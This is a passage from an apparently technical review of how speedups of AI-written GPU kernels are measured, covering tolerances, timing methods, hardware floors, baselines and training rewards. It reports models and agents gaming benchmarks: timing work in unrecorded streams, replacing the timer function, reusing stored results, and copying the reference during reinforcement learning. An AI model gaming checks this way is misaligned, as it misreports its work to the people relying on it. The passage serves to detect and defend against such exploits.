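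*MKEvolve* also measures the error of correct code over 20 runs and allows the largest error seen plus three standard deviations. It applies a separate limit to each intermediate result, because a later step can shrink an earlier mistake until the final comparison misses it. These intermediate checks work only when the kernel is available as separate stages. A fused kernel gains its speed by not writing out intermediate results, so the harness can't check them.

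A measured tolerance depends on the inputs used to measure it. Shi tested 13 operations from three libraries of human-written kernels (Liger-Kernel, Unsloth and vLLM). One of Liger's normalization kernels needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary inputs but 0.125 on rows of values close to zero, where the division magnifies every rounding error. When Shi applied Sarkar's 95th-percentile rule to these libraries, the rule rejected between 31% and 41% of later correct runs, compared with 1.1% in Sarkar's own data.

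Developers often respond to such false alarms by loosening the test. From the histories of 11 kernel libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One Liger test for bf16 now has an absolute tolerance of 10,000.

Part of the disagreement between a kernel and its reference comes from the reference's own error. For one value in a bf16 normalization gradient, Liger's kernel returned 0.00146484 and PyTorch returned 0.0018158. A calculation in 64-bit arithmetic, whose rounding errors are negligible here, gave 0.00146491. PyTorch was 24% off, and a comparison with it would have failed the accurate kernel. A harness can instead measure both implementations against the 64-bit answer and accept a candidate whose error is, for example, no more than twice PyTorch's. It also needs a small minimum allowance for cases where PyTorch is exactly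 right. The 64-bit reference run is slower and uses more memory.

Shi's own tool, numoracle, calculates the allowance for each output value from the actual inputs. The tester writes a reference program and marks the number format to which each step rounds. The tool computes the answer in 64-bit arithmetic, works out how much rounding error could have built up on the way, and rejects any output outside that range. To compare it with simpler rules, Shi made 53 small faulty edits to Liger's kernels, such as cutting off digits instead of rounding, or shifting the end of a row by one place:

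| Rule | Faulty edits found, of 53 | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for both terms | 26 | 0.2% |
| PyTorch's default test tolerances | 40 | 24.0% |
| Tuned on ordinary inputs, PyTorch reference | 53 | 19.9% |
| Tuned on ordinary inputs, 64-bit reference | 44 | 18.0% |
| numoracle | 50 | 0% |

The 64-bit reference alone helped little, because the tolerance still came from a narrow set of inputs. Shi also tried 400 ways of tuning a fixed tolerance. Those that kept false alarms to 1% on every group of inputs found at most 31 of the 53 faults.

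These results make a good case for calculating the allowance from the inputs, but numoracle would be harder to use on AI-written kernels. Someone has to write an annotated reference for every operation. The annotations also fix the precision of each step, and a kernel may reasonably use a different one. The harness would have to specify the allowed precisions in advance, as benchmarks arguably should anyway.

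Shah and Shrestha use a simpler formula for sums, which allows an error of about 4ε√N times the scale of the data. They checked their thresholds by adding errors of known size to correct outputs and finding how large an error had to be before the test failed. Any benchmark could use this method to check whether its threshold lies between normal rounding error and the error from a real mistake.

In their audit of real AI-written kernels, KernelBench's tighter later defaults, including 0.0001 for fp32, still passed 1,263 of the 1,487 kernels that only their verifier had rejected. The tighter defaults rejected about 240 more kernels in total. The verifier also rejected nearly all of those, so there were few false alarms by its standards. Most of the remaining faults can't be caught by any tolerance. The most common was returning an ordinary number where the reference returns a NaN or an infinity,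 and random inputs of ordinary size rarely produce either.

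## Timing measurements: work the clock does not see

A kernel can pass a strict correctness test and still have a false speedup, because a harness normally checks the output of some runs and times others. In July 2025, Li and colleagues reported that CUDA-L1 made KernelBench's tasks 17.7 times as fast on average. Within weeks they lowered the figure to 3.12 times, because the timer had stopped before many of the kernels finished.

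### How to time a kernel

SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark of 235 kernel tasks that NVIDIA released in March 2026, has one of the more careful timing procedures. As Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe it, the harness does the following:

1. It locks the GPU's clock speed, at 1,500 MHz for the B200, and runs one benchmark at a time on each GPU.
2. It runs the kernel ten times to warm up.
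3. Before each timed run, it writes zeros to a 256 MB block of memory, which pushes old data out of the GPU's cache, and copies the inputs to new addresses.
4. It places one event before the kernel and one after it, and reads the time between them.
5. It times 50 runs in this way, repeats the whole trial three times and reports the mean.

Leaving out any of these steps can produce a false speedup. Without warm-up runs, one-time setup work such as loading libraries is counted in the time of whichever program runs first. Suppose the reference takes 1 millisecond per run plus 50 milliseconds of one-time setup, and the harness averages ten runs. The harness records 6 milliseconds for the reference, so an equally fast candidate that runs second can score a 6x speedup.

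If the harness used a CPU timer without synchronising, a candidate that launches one kernel would score a speedup of about 7x over a reference that launches seven small ones, however long the candidate's kernel takes to run.

The cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. KernelBench's original softmax task has an input of 16 × 16,384 numbers, or 1 MiB, which easily fits in the cache of a data-centre GPU. A candidate timed straight after the reference may read the input from the cache, while the reference had to fetch it from slow memory. Even if both start with the input in the cache, their times can be shorter than in a real program, where other work has usually replaced that data.

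Repeating each measurement reduces random timing error, which is a bigger problem when searching for the fastest of many kernels than when timing just one. If timings have a standard deviation of 3%, the fastest of 100 equally good kernels will look about 7.5% faster than it is, because the largest of 100 normally distributed errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations. Averaging 100 runs of each kernel cuts this to about 0.75%, but only if the errors are independent. A GPU that slows down as it heats up shifts many timings in the same direction, so the harness locks its clock speed.

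Li and colleagues took even more care to limit random error. They gave each candidate its own GPU and alternated it with the reference, in random order, for 30 minutes, completing tens of thousands to a million rounds. They divided the results into seven groups, discarded evaluations in which the groups differed too much, and used the median of the group averages. They confirmed large speedups on a second GPU, where the result had to match within 10%. These checks could not reveal the error in their results, because the clock stopped too early in every round and on every GPU.

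### Work still running when the clock stops

KernelBench placed both timing events in the main stream, so its measurements could leave out work that a candidate launched in another stream. Suppose PyTorch and the candidate both take 10 milliseconds for a task, but the closing event fires after 0.02 milliseconds. The recorded speedup is then 500x. Synchronising after the closing event has fired does not change the recorded time.

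In the early August revision of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that 82 of their 250 kernels (32.8%) had exploited this weakness and that the resulting 18x average was "entirely artificial". The first version also discussed reward hacking but described only two other exploits: shrinking a task's dimensions and reusing stored results.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speedup | 17.7x | 3.12x |
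| 75th percentile | 7.08x | 2.25x |
| Median | 1.81x | 1.42x |
| 25th percentile | 1.22x | 1.17x |
| Largest speedup | 449x | 120x |
| Tasks faster than PyTorch, of 250 | 242 | 240 |

If the other 168 kernels averaged 3.12x, the 82 affected kernels must have had false speedups averaging about 48x to bring the overall mean to 17.7x. The number of tasks on which CUDA-L1 beat PyTorch hardly changed, so fast_1 would have been almost no help in detecting the problem. The stable count doesn't show that the 82 original kernels were really slightly faster than PyTorch, because Li and colleagues may have replaced them before the revision.

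The first version also contained a clue in its mean speedups, which were 12.3x on Level 1, 6.39x on Level 2 and 50.8x on the complete networks of Level 3. Level 3 had a fifth of the tasks but accounted for about 58% of the summed speedup. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that their model was particularly good at complex computations. Running work on a hidden stream would produce the same pattern, because the recorded time stays near 0.02 milliseconds while PyTorch's time grows with the task. The largest Level 3 speedup fell from 449x to 24.8x in the revised results.

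Li and colleagues corrected the timing by making the harness wait for all streams before recording the end time. This change does not reject any correct kernel. A program that uses a second stream properly makes the main stream wait for that stream before anything uses the result. The closing event therefore waits too, so the original harness already timed such programs correctly. A kernel without that wait is also faulty in ordinary use, because the next operation in the main stream may read an unfinished output.

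NVIDIA instead banned extra streams altogether. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that candidates may be unable to match a baseline built with torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, but consider this acceptable because kernels for large language models usually gain little from extra streams. The ban does rule out a legitimate technique for smaller operations that can run in parallel.

Waiting for every stream catches only work that the candidate has already launched. Lin and colleagues found submissions that handed the work to a background thread of the main program, which could launch it after the clock had stopped. Others returned an object that looked like a PyTorch result but computed its values only when the harness compared it with the reference. The harness therefore counts the running threads and accepts only ordinary PyTorch tensors that already contain their values.

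### Work finished before the clock starts

A harness usually times a kernel on the same inputs many times. A candidate can compute the answer once, during the correctness check or the warm-up, then return a stored copy during the timed runs. Li and colleagues saw their model do this during training. The code it wrote stored each result under the input's memory address and returned that result whenever the address came up again. They added a rule to the prompt that forbade reusing results, but this works only if the model obeys it.

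Clearing the GPU's cache doesn't stop a kernel from reusing a stored answer, because the answer is in ordinary GPU memory. Copying the inputs before each run helps, but PyTorch may put the copy in memory it has just freed, at an address used in an earlier run. Lin and colleagues solve this by shifting the address by 256 bytes on each run. They also test correctness several times with different random inputs, which catches a kernel that computes only on its first call and then repeats that answer.

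The copied inputs still contain the same numbers, so a kernel that compared the numbers could recognise them at any address. To detect this kind of reuse, Lin and colleagues rely on a language model that reads the code.

One of their examples could easily have been an accident. A CUDA graph is a recording of a sequence of kernel launches, which the GPU can replay with much less launch overhead. PyTorch records the graph in a separate stream. The submission didn't pass that stream to a kernel written with another library, so during recording the kernel ran immediately and wrote the correct answer to the output buffer, and the graph stayed empty. Every timed replay then did nothing and took almost no time, but the correct answer was still in the buffer.

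### Checking the output of the timed run

An empty graph passes because the harness never checks whether the timed run produced any output. The harness should time the kernel on input values the kernel has not received before, then compare that run's output with the reference. Both steps are needed because a kernel could return a stored answer from an earlier run. Without the comparison, the old answer would go unnoticed, and if the input values were repeated, it would be correct and pass the comparison.

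The harness should also copy the output in the main stream straight after the closing event, before it synchronises the other streams, so that the copy will contain unfinished values if work in another stream is still running. If the harness waits for all streams first, that work will finish before the copy and the output will look correct.

Checking every timed run can be slow, since the reference has to run each time, but a few random checks go a long way. Suppose a kernel skips the work in a share f of its timed runs, at no cost in time, and otherwise runs at PyTorch's speed. Its mean time falls to 1 − f of PyTorch's, so its false speedup is

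S = 1 / (1 − f)

If the harness checks k runs chosen at random, the chance that the kernel did the work in all of them is about

(1 − f)ᵏ = 1 / Sᵏ

With five checks, a false 2x speedup goes undetected about 3% of the time, and a false 10x speedup once in 100,000. The formula holds only if the candidate cannot detect which runs the harness will check and the harness reports the mean time. If the harness reports the median instead, a kernel can skip just over half of its runs and show an enormous speedup, with the same 3% chance of going undetected.

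This check needn't reject every kernel that reuses stored work. A trained network's weights stay fixed during use while its inputs change, so rearranging the weights once into a faster layout is a sensible optimisation. A kernel that does this still gives the right answer for every new input, and would fail only if the harness also changed the weights between runs. The task description therefore has to specify which values are fixed.

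### Tampering with the clock

Python lets a program replace functions while it is running. Some submissions that Lin and colleagues examined used this to replace the function that reports the time between two events with one that reports a shorter time. Like the code that fetched METR's reference answer, this is hard to explain as a programming mistake. SOL-ExecBench records the memory addresses of its important timing functions and checks that they are unchanged after the candidate runs.

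These attempts came from NVIDIA's own kernel-writing agents, which were trying to produce strong baselines for the benchmark. The harness and the language-model judge rejected 589 of their submissions, or 14.5%:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work in unrecorded streams | 100 | 2.5% |
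| Stored results | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other, including background threads | about 29 | about 0.7% |

Excluding those that used lower precision, about 330 submissions, or 8%, tried to appear faster by manipulating the timer or moving work outside the timed period. The true share could be higher, because the table includes only what the checks caught, or lower, because Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected kernels were legitimate.

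The 8% is not comparable with the 32.8% in CUDA-L1, because NVIDIA counted every submission, while Li and colleagues counted the kernels produced by a search for the highest speedup, which favours exploits.

### Short tasks and cold processors

Some wrong timings need no exploit at all. In KernelBench's shortest original tasks, launch overhead was enough to distort the scores. If this overhead is o, the reference spends r on the GPU and the candidate spends c, the recorded speedup is

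(o + r) / (o + c)

The original ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds. If 0.010 of that was overhead and 0.003 was work, a kernel that halved the work would take 0.0115 milliseconds, a speedup of only 1.13x. Halving the overhead instead would cut the time to 0.008 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.6x, although the kernel would be no faster on a large input.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence credits Tri Dao, the creator of FlashAttention, with noticing the problem. In version 0.1, the developers enlarged the short tasks and shrank those that took more than 15 milliseconds. With the same 0.010 milliseconds of overhead, a kernel that halves the work on the enlarged 6.97-millisecond ReLU task scores almost exactly 2x, while one that only halves the overhead scores about 1x. The larger inputs also reduce the effect of the cache because most no longer fit in it.

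Many kernels in real use are short. Wafer's benchmark of six operations for running language models includes one that takes about 18 microseconds on a B200. When a kernel is that short, the state of the CPU that launches it can change the measured time.

Wafer's harness timed the reference, spent about 30 seconds compiling the candidate and then timed the candidate. During compilation, the operating system moved the program to another processor core. The data needed to launch kernels was not in the new core's cache, so the first launches were slow. For Wafer, Arellano, in *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, measured the effect on a single kernel:

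| Measurement | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Reference, before compilation | 16.39 |
| Candidate, no warm-up | 23.64 |
| Candidate, 10 warm-up runs | 18.45 |
| Candidate, no warm-up, program fixed to one core | 18.89 |

Without a warm-up, the candidate looked 44% slower than the reference. Arellano writes that it was 12% faster once warm, but by his own figures it was about 13% slower, at 18.45 microseconds against 16.39. The cold core accounts for the 28% difference between the candidate's two times. If the harness had instead timed the reference on the cold core and the candidate on a warm one, the error would have favoured the candidate, and two identical kernels could have appeared to show a 1.28x speedup.

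The company now keeps the program on one core during compilation and has raised its warm-up from 500 runs to 5,000. Arellano's measurements suggest that ten runs would have been enough for this kernel, and he notes that 500 were already enough for Wafer's published suite. KernelBench has a smaller margin with only three warm-up runs, but a few microseconds matter much less in its longer tasks.

### What makes a timing independent

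Running the candidate in a separate process protects the harness from some kinds of interference. SOL-ExecBench runs each submission in its own process, so it can't affect the next one, and prepares the reference's outputs and timings outside that process. But the functions that time the candidate still run in the candidate's process, so they need the address check.

A clock in a separate process would be harder to tamper with. It would also count the time needed to send inputs and collect outputs, so it would be too crude to measure a 10% gain, but it could still catch a large false speedup. If a kernel's recorded time is 0.02 milliseconds but it really takes 10, a thousand runs will take ten seconds instead of 0.02. The separate process has to send new inputs and wait for every output, or a kernel that returns stored results would also pass.

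Repeating a benchmark on a second machine helps catch errors caused by overheating, a faulty chip or a busy processor, but not work that the timing code leaves out. The first version of CUDA-L1 reported a mean speedup between 13.9x and 19.0x on each of six GPU models, from the consumer RTX 3090 to the H100. This consistency was weaker confirmation than it looked, because a stream left out of the timing on one GPU is left out on the others as well.

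An outside operator is most useful when they also write or correct the timing code. Users exposed Sakana's kernel this way in February 2025. In the Hugging Face discussion of Li and colleagues' paper, a tester reported that he and others had found missing synchronisation, uncleared caches and kernels that passed by reusing results stored during warm-up but gave wrong answers afterwards. He had picked five tasks at random, corrected the measurements and found speedups below 1.5x on all of them.

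Five tasks are a small sample, but the result is lower than even the revised figures suggest. With a median of 1.42x and a 75th percentile of 2.25x, a little over half of the revised kernels should fall below 1.5x, so the chance that five kernels picked at random would all do so is about 4%. Part of the difference arises because the tester also removed PyTorch settings and CUDA graphs that Li and colleagues had given to their kernels but not to the baseline. Li and colleagues replied that they had corrected the synchronisation and added comparisons with stronger baselines, and they released the modified benchmark code so that others could repeat the timings.

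## Hardware limits and fair baselines

Most of the timing checks described so far target a known trick, such as a second stream or a stored answer. Comparing the reported time with the GPU's physical limits works even when nobody knows the trick, because no code can make the chip calculate or move data faster than its peak rates. The comparison needs only the reported time, the tensor sizes and the chip's data sheet.

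### The shortest possible time

A kernel has to carry out a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain number of bytes to and from the GPU's main memory. It can do both at once, so the shortest possible time, the hardware floor, is the longer of the two:

time ≥ max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence works through an example in the announcement of KernelBench's version 0.1, the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bf16 on an H100:

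- Each output entry takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion operations. At 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOPS), that is about 0.138 milliseconds.
- Reading two matrices and writing one, at two bytes per entry, moves about 101 million bytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

The floor is therefore 0.138 milliseconds, and a shorter time means that something is wrong.

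NVIDIA's H100 data sheet lists a peak rate of 1,979 TFLOPS for bf16, twice the figure in the example, but that rate applies only to matrices whose zeros follow a fixed pattern that lets the chip skip them. Another version of the data sheet, from NVIDIA (2024), has a footnote giving half the listed rates for ordinary matrices. Using the higher rate for ordinary matrices gives a floor of 0.069 milliseconds, low enough for a kernel that skips a third of the work to pass.

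Real kernels run slower than the hardware limit because they never keep every part of the chip fully busy. Stanford Scaling Intelligence therefore advises looking more closely at any kernel that exactly matches the limit. Wafer's staff first became suspicious of their 104x softmax kernel because of the same arithmetic.

### The floor applied to the 374x ReLU

This check is easy to apply to GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returned its input unchanged because the test contained no negative numbers. The tensor has 4,096 × 393,216 values of four bytes each, or 6.44 gigabytes (GB). A ReLU reads every value and writes one back for each, so it moves 12.9 GB in total. The arithmetic takes almost no time, but moving the data takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 that *KernelBench-Verified* used, which has a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second according to NVIDIA.

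A 374x speedup would be possible only if PyTorch took a full second on the task. Stanford Scaling Intelligence measured PyTorch at 6.97 milliseconds on an H100, which has less bandwidth than an H200. If PyTorch is no slower on the H200, the kernel's recorded time was at most 0.019 milliseconds, less than 1/140 of the floor. The speedup could therefore be ruled out without testing the kernel on negative numbers.

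The maximum speedup a task allows is the baseline's time divided by the floor. For this ReLU, the maximum is about 2.6x, even with PyTorch's slower H100 time. It is much higher for the GELU task on which GPT-5.5 scored 8.5x, because a fused kernel makes one pass over the data while PyTorch makes seven. A speedup of 7x or somewhat more is therefore plausible for that task.

### False speedups above the floor, and correct kernels below it

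Comparing a kernel's runtime with the physical minimum doesn't catch exploits that take longer than that minimum. If PyTorch runs a multiplication at 60% of the chip's peak rate, a kernel that appears to achieve a 1.5x speedup by skipping a third of the output still appears to run at only 90% of the peak. Kimi K2.6's hinge-loss kernel applied its labels to the wrong dimension but read every prediction, as a correct kernel would, so its runtime could be normal for a correct kernel.

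A correct kernel can also run faster than the supposed minimum time if that minimum was calculated badly. One example is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, where some researchers call the shortcut an exploit and others call it a discovery. For N = M = 4,096, the reference computes the full matrix product, which takes 137 billion operations, or about 2.05 milliseconds at the H100's ordinary 32-bit rate of 67 TFLOPS. A kernel can get the same result by scaling each row, which moves only 134 million bytes and takes 0.04 milliseconds. A tester who calculated the minimum from the reference's operations would reject a correct kernel for being up to 50 times too fast.

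The floor therefore has to be based on the fastest valid algorithm, and nobody can be sure they have found it. Even for ordinary matrices, Strassen's algorithm replaces eight block multiplications with seven, which would lower the 0.138 milliseconds to about 0.121. The floor also depends on the input values. A ReLU kernel could read the whole tensor and return the input unchanged if it found no negative numbers. It would be correct on every input and would need only 1.3 milliseconds on this one, half the floor calculated above. GPT-5.5's kernel took far less time than that because it didn't read any of the tensor.

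The memory part of the formula also assumes that the data start in main memory. On KernelBench's small original tasks, the data could already be in the cache, so a kernel could finish sooner than the formula's limit without cheating, unless the harness clears the cache first.

A time below the floor is therefore a reason to read the code. If the code is a valid simplification, the tester should correct the floor.

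### Scoring kernels by their distance from the floor

NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench builds the floor into the score. ("SOL" stands for speed of light, the engineers' name for the limit.) Lin and colleagues wrote a program, SOLAR, that calculates the floor for each task. It works in three steps:

1. It runs the PyTorch reference and records each operation and the sizes of the tensors.
2. It rewrites the operations in a standard index notation. If it has no rule for an operation, a language model writes one, and SOLAR compares the result with PyTorch's output.
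3. It counts the arithmetic and the bytes that a fully fused kernel would need, then applies the formula above at the GPU's locked clock speed.

In one task, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, a fused kernel moves about 126 million bytes. Moving them would take 0.016 milliseconds at the B200's 8 terabytes per second, but the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so the kernel can't run faster than that.

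With T_k for the candidate's time, T_b for the baseline's and T_floor for the floor, the score of a correct kernel is

S = (T_b − T_floor) / ((T_k − T_floor) + (T_b − T_floor))

An incorrect kernel gets a SOL score of 0. Suppose the floor is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A correct kernel then scores 0.25 if it takes 200 microseconds, 0.5 if it takes 100, 0.67 if it takes 75, and 1 if it reaches the floor. If a kernel's time is below the floor, Lin and colleagues treat that as a reason to check both the kernel and the floor. The score also limits the damage from any exploit they miss, because one task can add at most 0.01 to an average over 100 tasks, however large its false speedup.

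NVIDIA's own kernel-writing agents reached a median score of 0.732 against the PyTorch references, so the typical kernel closed about 63% of the gap to the floor. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup and its distance from the floor, because a kernel can be ten times as fast as an inefficient reference and still take ten times as long as the floor.

By definition, a kernel that closes a share h of the gap between the reference and the floor scores exactly 1/(2 − h) against that reference. The correlation of 0.98 that they report between the score and the share of the gap closed follows from this definition, so it isn't evidence that the score works, although they present it as such.

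SOLAR considers only tensor shapes, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss savings from repeated values or algebraic simplification. Its floor for the diagonal-matrix task would have the fault described above unless someone corrected it by hand.

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score for Huawei's Ascend processors. In 63% of its 1,060 test cases, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic and so sets the limit. The paper's main argument for a hardware limit is that software baselines change. An unchanged kernel that scores 2x against one version of a library may score only 1.4x against the next. The benchmark still keeps a software baseline at the 0.5 mark, so users can see whether a kernel improves on the code they already have.

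### A baseline with the fast mode switched off

KernelBench normally compares 32-bit kernels with PyTorch running at full 32-bit precision rather than in TF32, a faster mode that rounds the inputs of matrix multiplications and convolutions. The tensor cores still add up the products in 32 bits, according to NVIDIA's introduction to the format, and other operations are unaffected. TF32 raises the peak rate of an H200 from 67 to about 495 TFLOPS, a factor of 7.4. A candidate can turn it on for matrix multiplication with one line of PyTorch code and run several times faster than a baseline that doesn't use it, without organising its work any better.

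*KernelBench-Verified* therefore enables TF32 in the baseline, but the paper describes both the format and the hardware incorrectly. It states that TF32 has a 19-bit mantissa, which is the part of a number that holds its significant digits. The mantissa has 10 bits, and the full format has 19, including the sign bit and 8 exponent bits. A 19-bit mantissa would make TF32 about 500 times as precise as it is.

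The paper's speeds for the H200 are wrong too. It lists 1,979 TFLOPS for TF32 and 3,958 for bf16, but NVIDIA's data sheet (2023) lists 989 and 1,979. The 3,958 figure is for an 8-bit format. NVIDIA's rates also assume matrices with zeros that the hardware can skip. Without that assumption, the rates are about 495 and 989 TFLOPS, a quarter of what the paper states. The measured speedups don't depend on these numbers, but a minimum runtime calculated from them would be four times too low for any task limited by arithmetic.

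Using both the TF32 baseline and the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup from 1.43x to 0.88x. None of the seven models averaged above 1x at any level, although GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems.

The baseline accounts for most of the fall:

- On Level 1, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the TF32 baseline lowered it further to 0.90x.
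- On Level 2, where most tasks contain a large multiplication or convolution, the TF32 baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67x to 0.88x. The hidden tests then took it to 0.85x.

Across all levels, the new baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 of the 250 problems. The hidden tests had no effect on 53 of those problems.

The 0.88x figure comes from testing one model with one procedure in May 2026, and it may be out of date. Newer models have appeared since then, including GPT-5.6, which Agarwal and colleagues tested, and a search with feedback would probably find faster kernels.

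### Real gains in bf16

The Meta and Stanford researchers repeated the experiment in bf16, where PyTorch uses the tensor cores without being told to. The Level 2 averages changed considerably:

| Model | Speedup, 32-bit with TF32 baseline | Speedup, bf16 | Problems with a correct bf16 kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85x | 1.63x | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73x | 1.24x | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65x | 1.19x | 77.3% |
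| Kimi K2.6 | 0.62x | 1.10x | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.57x | 1.08x | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.62x | 0.98x | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60x | 0.81x | 60.8% |

Five of the seven models beat PyTorch on average with kernels that passed the hidden tests. The gains come mainly from fusion. Some of the increase may come from the same selection effect as with a tight tolerance, because fewer problems have a correct kernel in bf16. This selection effect is a serious concern for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 38.1%, and a smaller one for GPT-5.5.

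*KernelBench-Verified* attributes the difference to the balance between arithmetic and memory. Multiplication takes half as long in bf16 as in TF32, so the memory traffic that fusion saves should account for a larger share of the total time. But a bf16 value also occupies two bytes instead of four, which halves the memory traffic, so the share should stay about the same.

The paper's main example points to another explanation. Problem 94 of Level 2 is a matrix multiplication followed by four quick operations. GPT-5.5 fused those four into one kernel and left the multiplication to NVIDIA's library. Its solution scored 0.21x against the TF32 baseline and 1.70x in bf16. By the paper's estimate, the TF32 baseline takes about 0.95 milliseconds, 0.8 of them for the multiplication, so a solution scoring 0.21x must have taken about 4.5 milliseconds. Poor fusion of operations that originally took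 0.15 milliseconds is unlikely to add that much time. Running the multiplication at full 32-bit precision could, because the peak rate is 7.4 times lower than with TF32.

The correction changes only the baseline's time, so a candidate that calls the library without enabling TF32 may run at full precision against a baseline that uses TF32. If that happened often, the original comparison overstated the speedups of kernels that used TF32, and the corrected one understates the speedups of kernels that didn't. Some of the fall from 1.43x to 0.88x would then come from comparing more accurate kernels with a less accurate baseline. Timing both sides with TF32 on would resolve this. The bf16 experiment comes close to such a test, so its 1.63x is better evidence of what GPT-5.5 can do on Level 2 than the 0.85x.

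### Is a slow baseline an exploit?

Using TF32 where the task allows it is not cheating. The kernel is faster, and the model that wrote it may not have had information about the baseline's settings. But the claim based on this comparison is wrong, because a user could have gotten most of the same speedup by enabling TF32 with one line of PyTorch.

Lin and colleagues class lower precision as an exploit, but they accept a conversion to fewer bits if the kernel still meets a tight tolerance and returns the required format. The two benchmarks differ mostly in what the task requires. If the task description states the permitted precision, the harness can enforce it for the candidate kernel and let the baseline use it too.

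A fairer baseline also makes the hardware floor more useful. If the task permits TF32, the floor for a large multiplication uses the TF32 rate, and a full-precision baseline takes at least 7.4 times as long as that floor. The floor therefore can't rule out a false 7x speedup. With a TF32 baseline that runs at 70% of the peak rate, it rules out any speedup above about 1.4x.

The same question about fusion applies to torch.compile, which automatically fuses many operations that PyTorch's default eager mode launches as separate kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* keeps the eager baseline because torch.compile fails on some programs, KernelBench's standard procedure uses eager mode, and beating a compiler is a different question from beating ordinary PyTorch. The paper acknowledges that a compiled baseline would make the models look worse on Levels 2 and 3.

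The first reason is easy to address because the harness can fall back on eager mode whenever compilation fails. The second, consistency with earlier scores, has some merit, but the harness could report speedups over both eager and compiled code. The third fits poorly with the paper's remark that a generated kernel has to outperform automatic compilation to be valuable. Someone deciding whether to adopt an AI-written kernel should compare it with the fastest version of the PyTorch code that already works, compiled or not. By that standard, even the 1.63x speedup in bf16 is provisional, since torch.compile might achieve part of the same fusion automatically.

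Kernels can also gain speed by using more memory. *KernelBench-Verified* found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels raised peak memory use. A faster kernel that no longer fits on the GPU beside the rest of a model can't replace the PyTorch code, so a fair comparison has to report both memory and time.

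## Training runs and a live competition: what happened when checks were added

A false kernel that gets past the harness during training does more harm than one that spoils a single benchmark score, because the model learns to write others like it. Several groups have therefore built checks into their training rewards, and the organisers of a live competition added a detector while people and AI agents were still submitting code. Only one of the training studies includes a run without the check.

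### Why training rewards a copied reference

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel-writing model of the same name, trained by reinforcement learning from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model writes a batch of kernels for a task, the harness scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write kernels like the high-scoring ones. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup.

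The first attempts used smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters that often fell back on PyTorch instead of producing a working CUDA kernel. It copied the reference, inherited the reference's code, or wrapped a broken kernel in an error handler that ran PyTorch when the kernel failed. These programs produced correct output with a speedup of about 1, so they scored about 1.3, more than the 0.8 that a genuine kernel would score at half of PyTorch's speed.

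The training method made this worse. It compares each score r with the others for the same task and reinforces a kernel in proportion to its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 15 of 16 kernels fail and the other, a copy of the reference, scores r. The mean is r/16 and the standard deviation is r√15/16, so the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.9. Because r cancels out, the copy is reinforced as strongly as a genuine 100x speedup would be. If eight of the 16 kernels were correct with equal scores, each would have an advantage of only 1. A model therefore learns most from its hacks on tasks it can't yet solve.

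Rewarding only the speedup above 1 would remove the reward for copying, but it would also remove most of the rewards for legitimate kernels. Before training, 11% of QwQ-32B's attempts produced a correct kernel, and only 3% produced one at least as fast as PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues instead moved to the larger model, which could earn rewards without cheating from the start, and added rules against the hacks they had seen.

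### Kevin's rules and the rise to 82%

Under the rules, a program scores 0 if its text contains PyTorch's neural-network functions, Python's error-handling keywords `try` or `except`, or the keyword `pass`, which appeared in the programs that inherited the reference. Baronio and colleagues also changed the harness. For example, they ran the candidate before the reference so that the candidate could not reuse the reference's leftover answer.

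Text rules take almost no compute to run, but they can reject legitimate code. A literal search for `pass` would reject a comment such as "one pass over the row". Baronio and colleagues describe one rule as a search for `torch.nn`, but the successful kernel they print uses `torch.nn.Module` and `torch.nn.Parameter`, so the rule they ran must have made exceptions.

Even the stronger model often fused the quick operations in a task but left the convolution, which takes most of the time, unchanged. Baronio and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, and another of their rules gives it 0. That rule changed the task itself, because under KernelBench's own rules this is a valid solution with a small gain.

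The trained model, Kevin, made 16 attempts at each of 100 tasks it had not seen, with eight rounds of feedback per attempt. It produced at least one correct kernel for 82% of the tasks, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. The share of attempts that produced a correct kernel rose from 11% to 46%, and the mean speedup of the best kernels rose from 0.53x to 1.10x.

These gains measure the effect of training, because both models faced the same rules and there was no run without the rules. A version trained without feedback between rounds also reached 82%, though its mean speedup was only 0.85x. Part of the rise may come from learning the rules, since a correct program that left one operation in PyTorch counted as a failure, and a model could fix that without getting better at avoiding wrong answers.

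### A training run without the check

*DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment. Liu and colleagues trained models to write kernels in Triton, a GPU language based on Python. The developers of an earlier model, AutoTriton, gave no reward to programs without the marker that declares a Triton kernel, but this did not stop the model from declaring a kernel and never calling it. Liu and colleagues found hacks in about 10% of AutoTriton's Level 1 programs.

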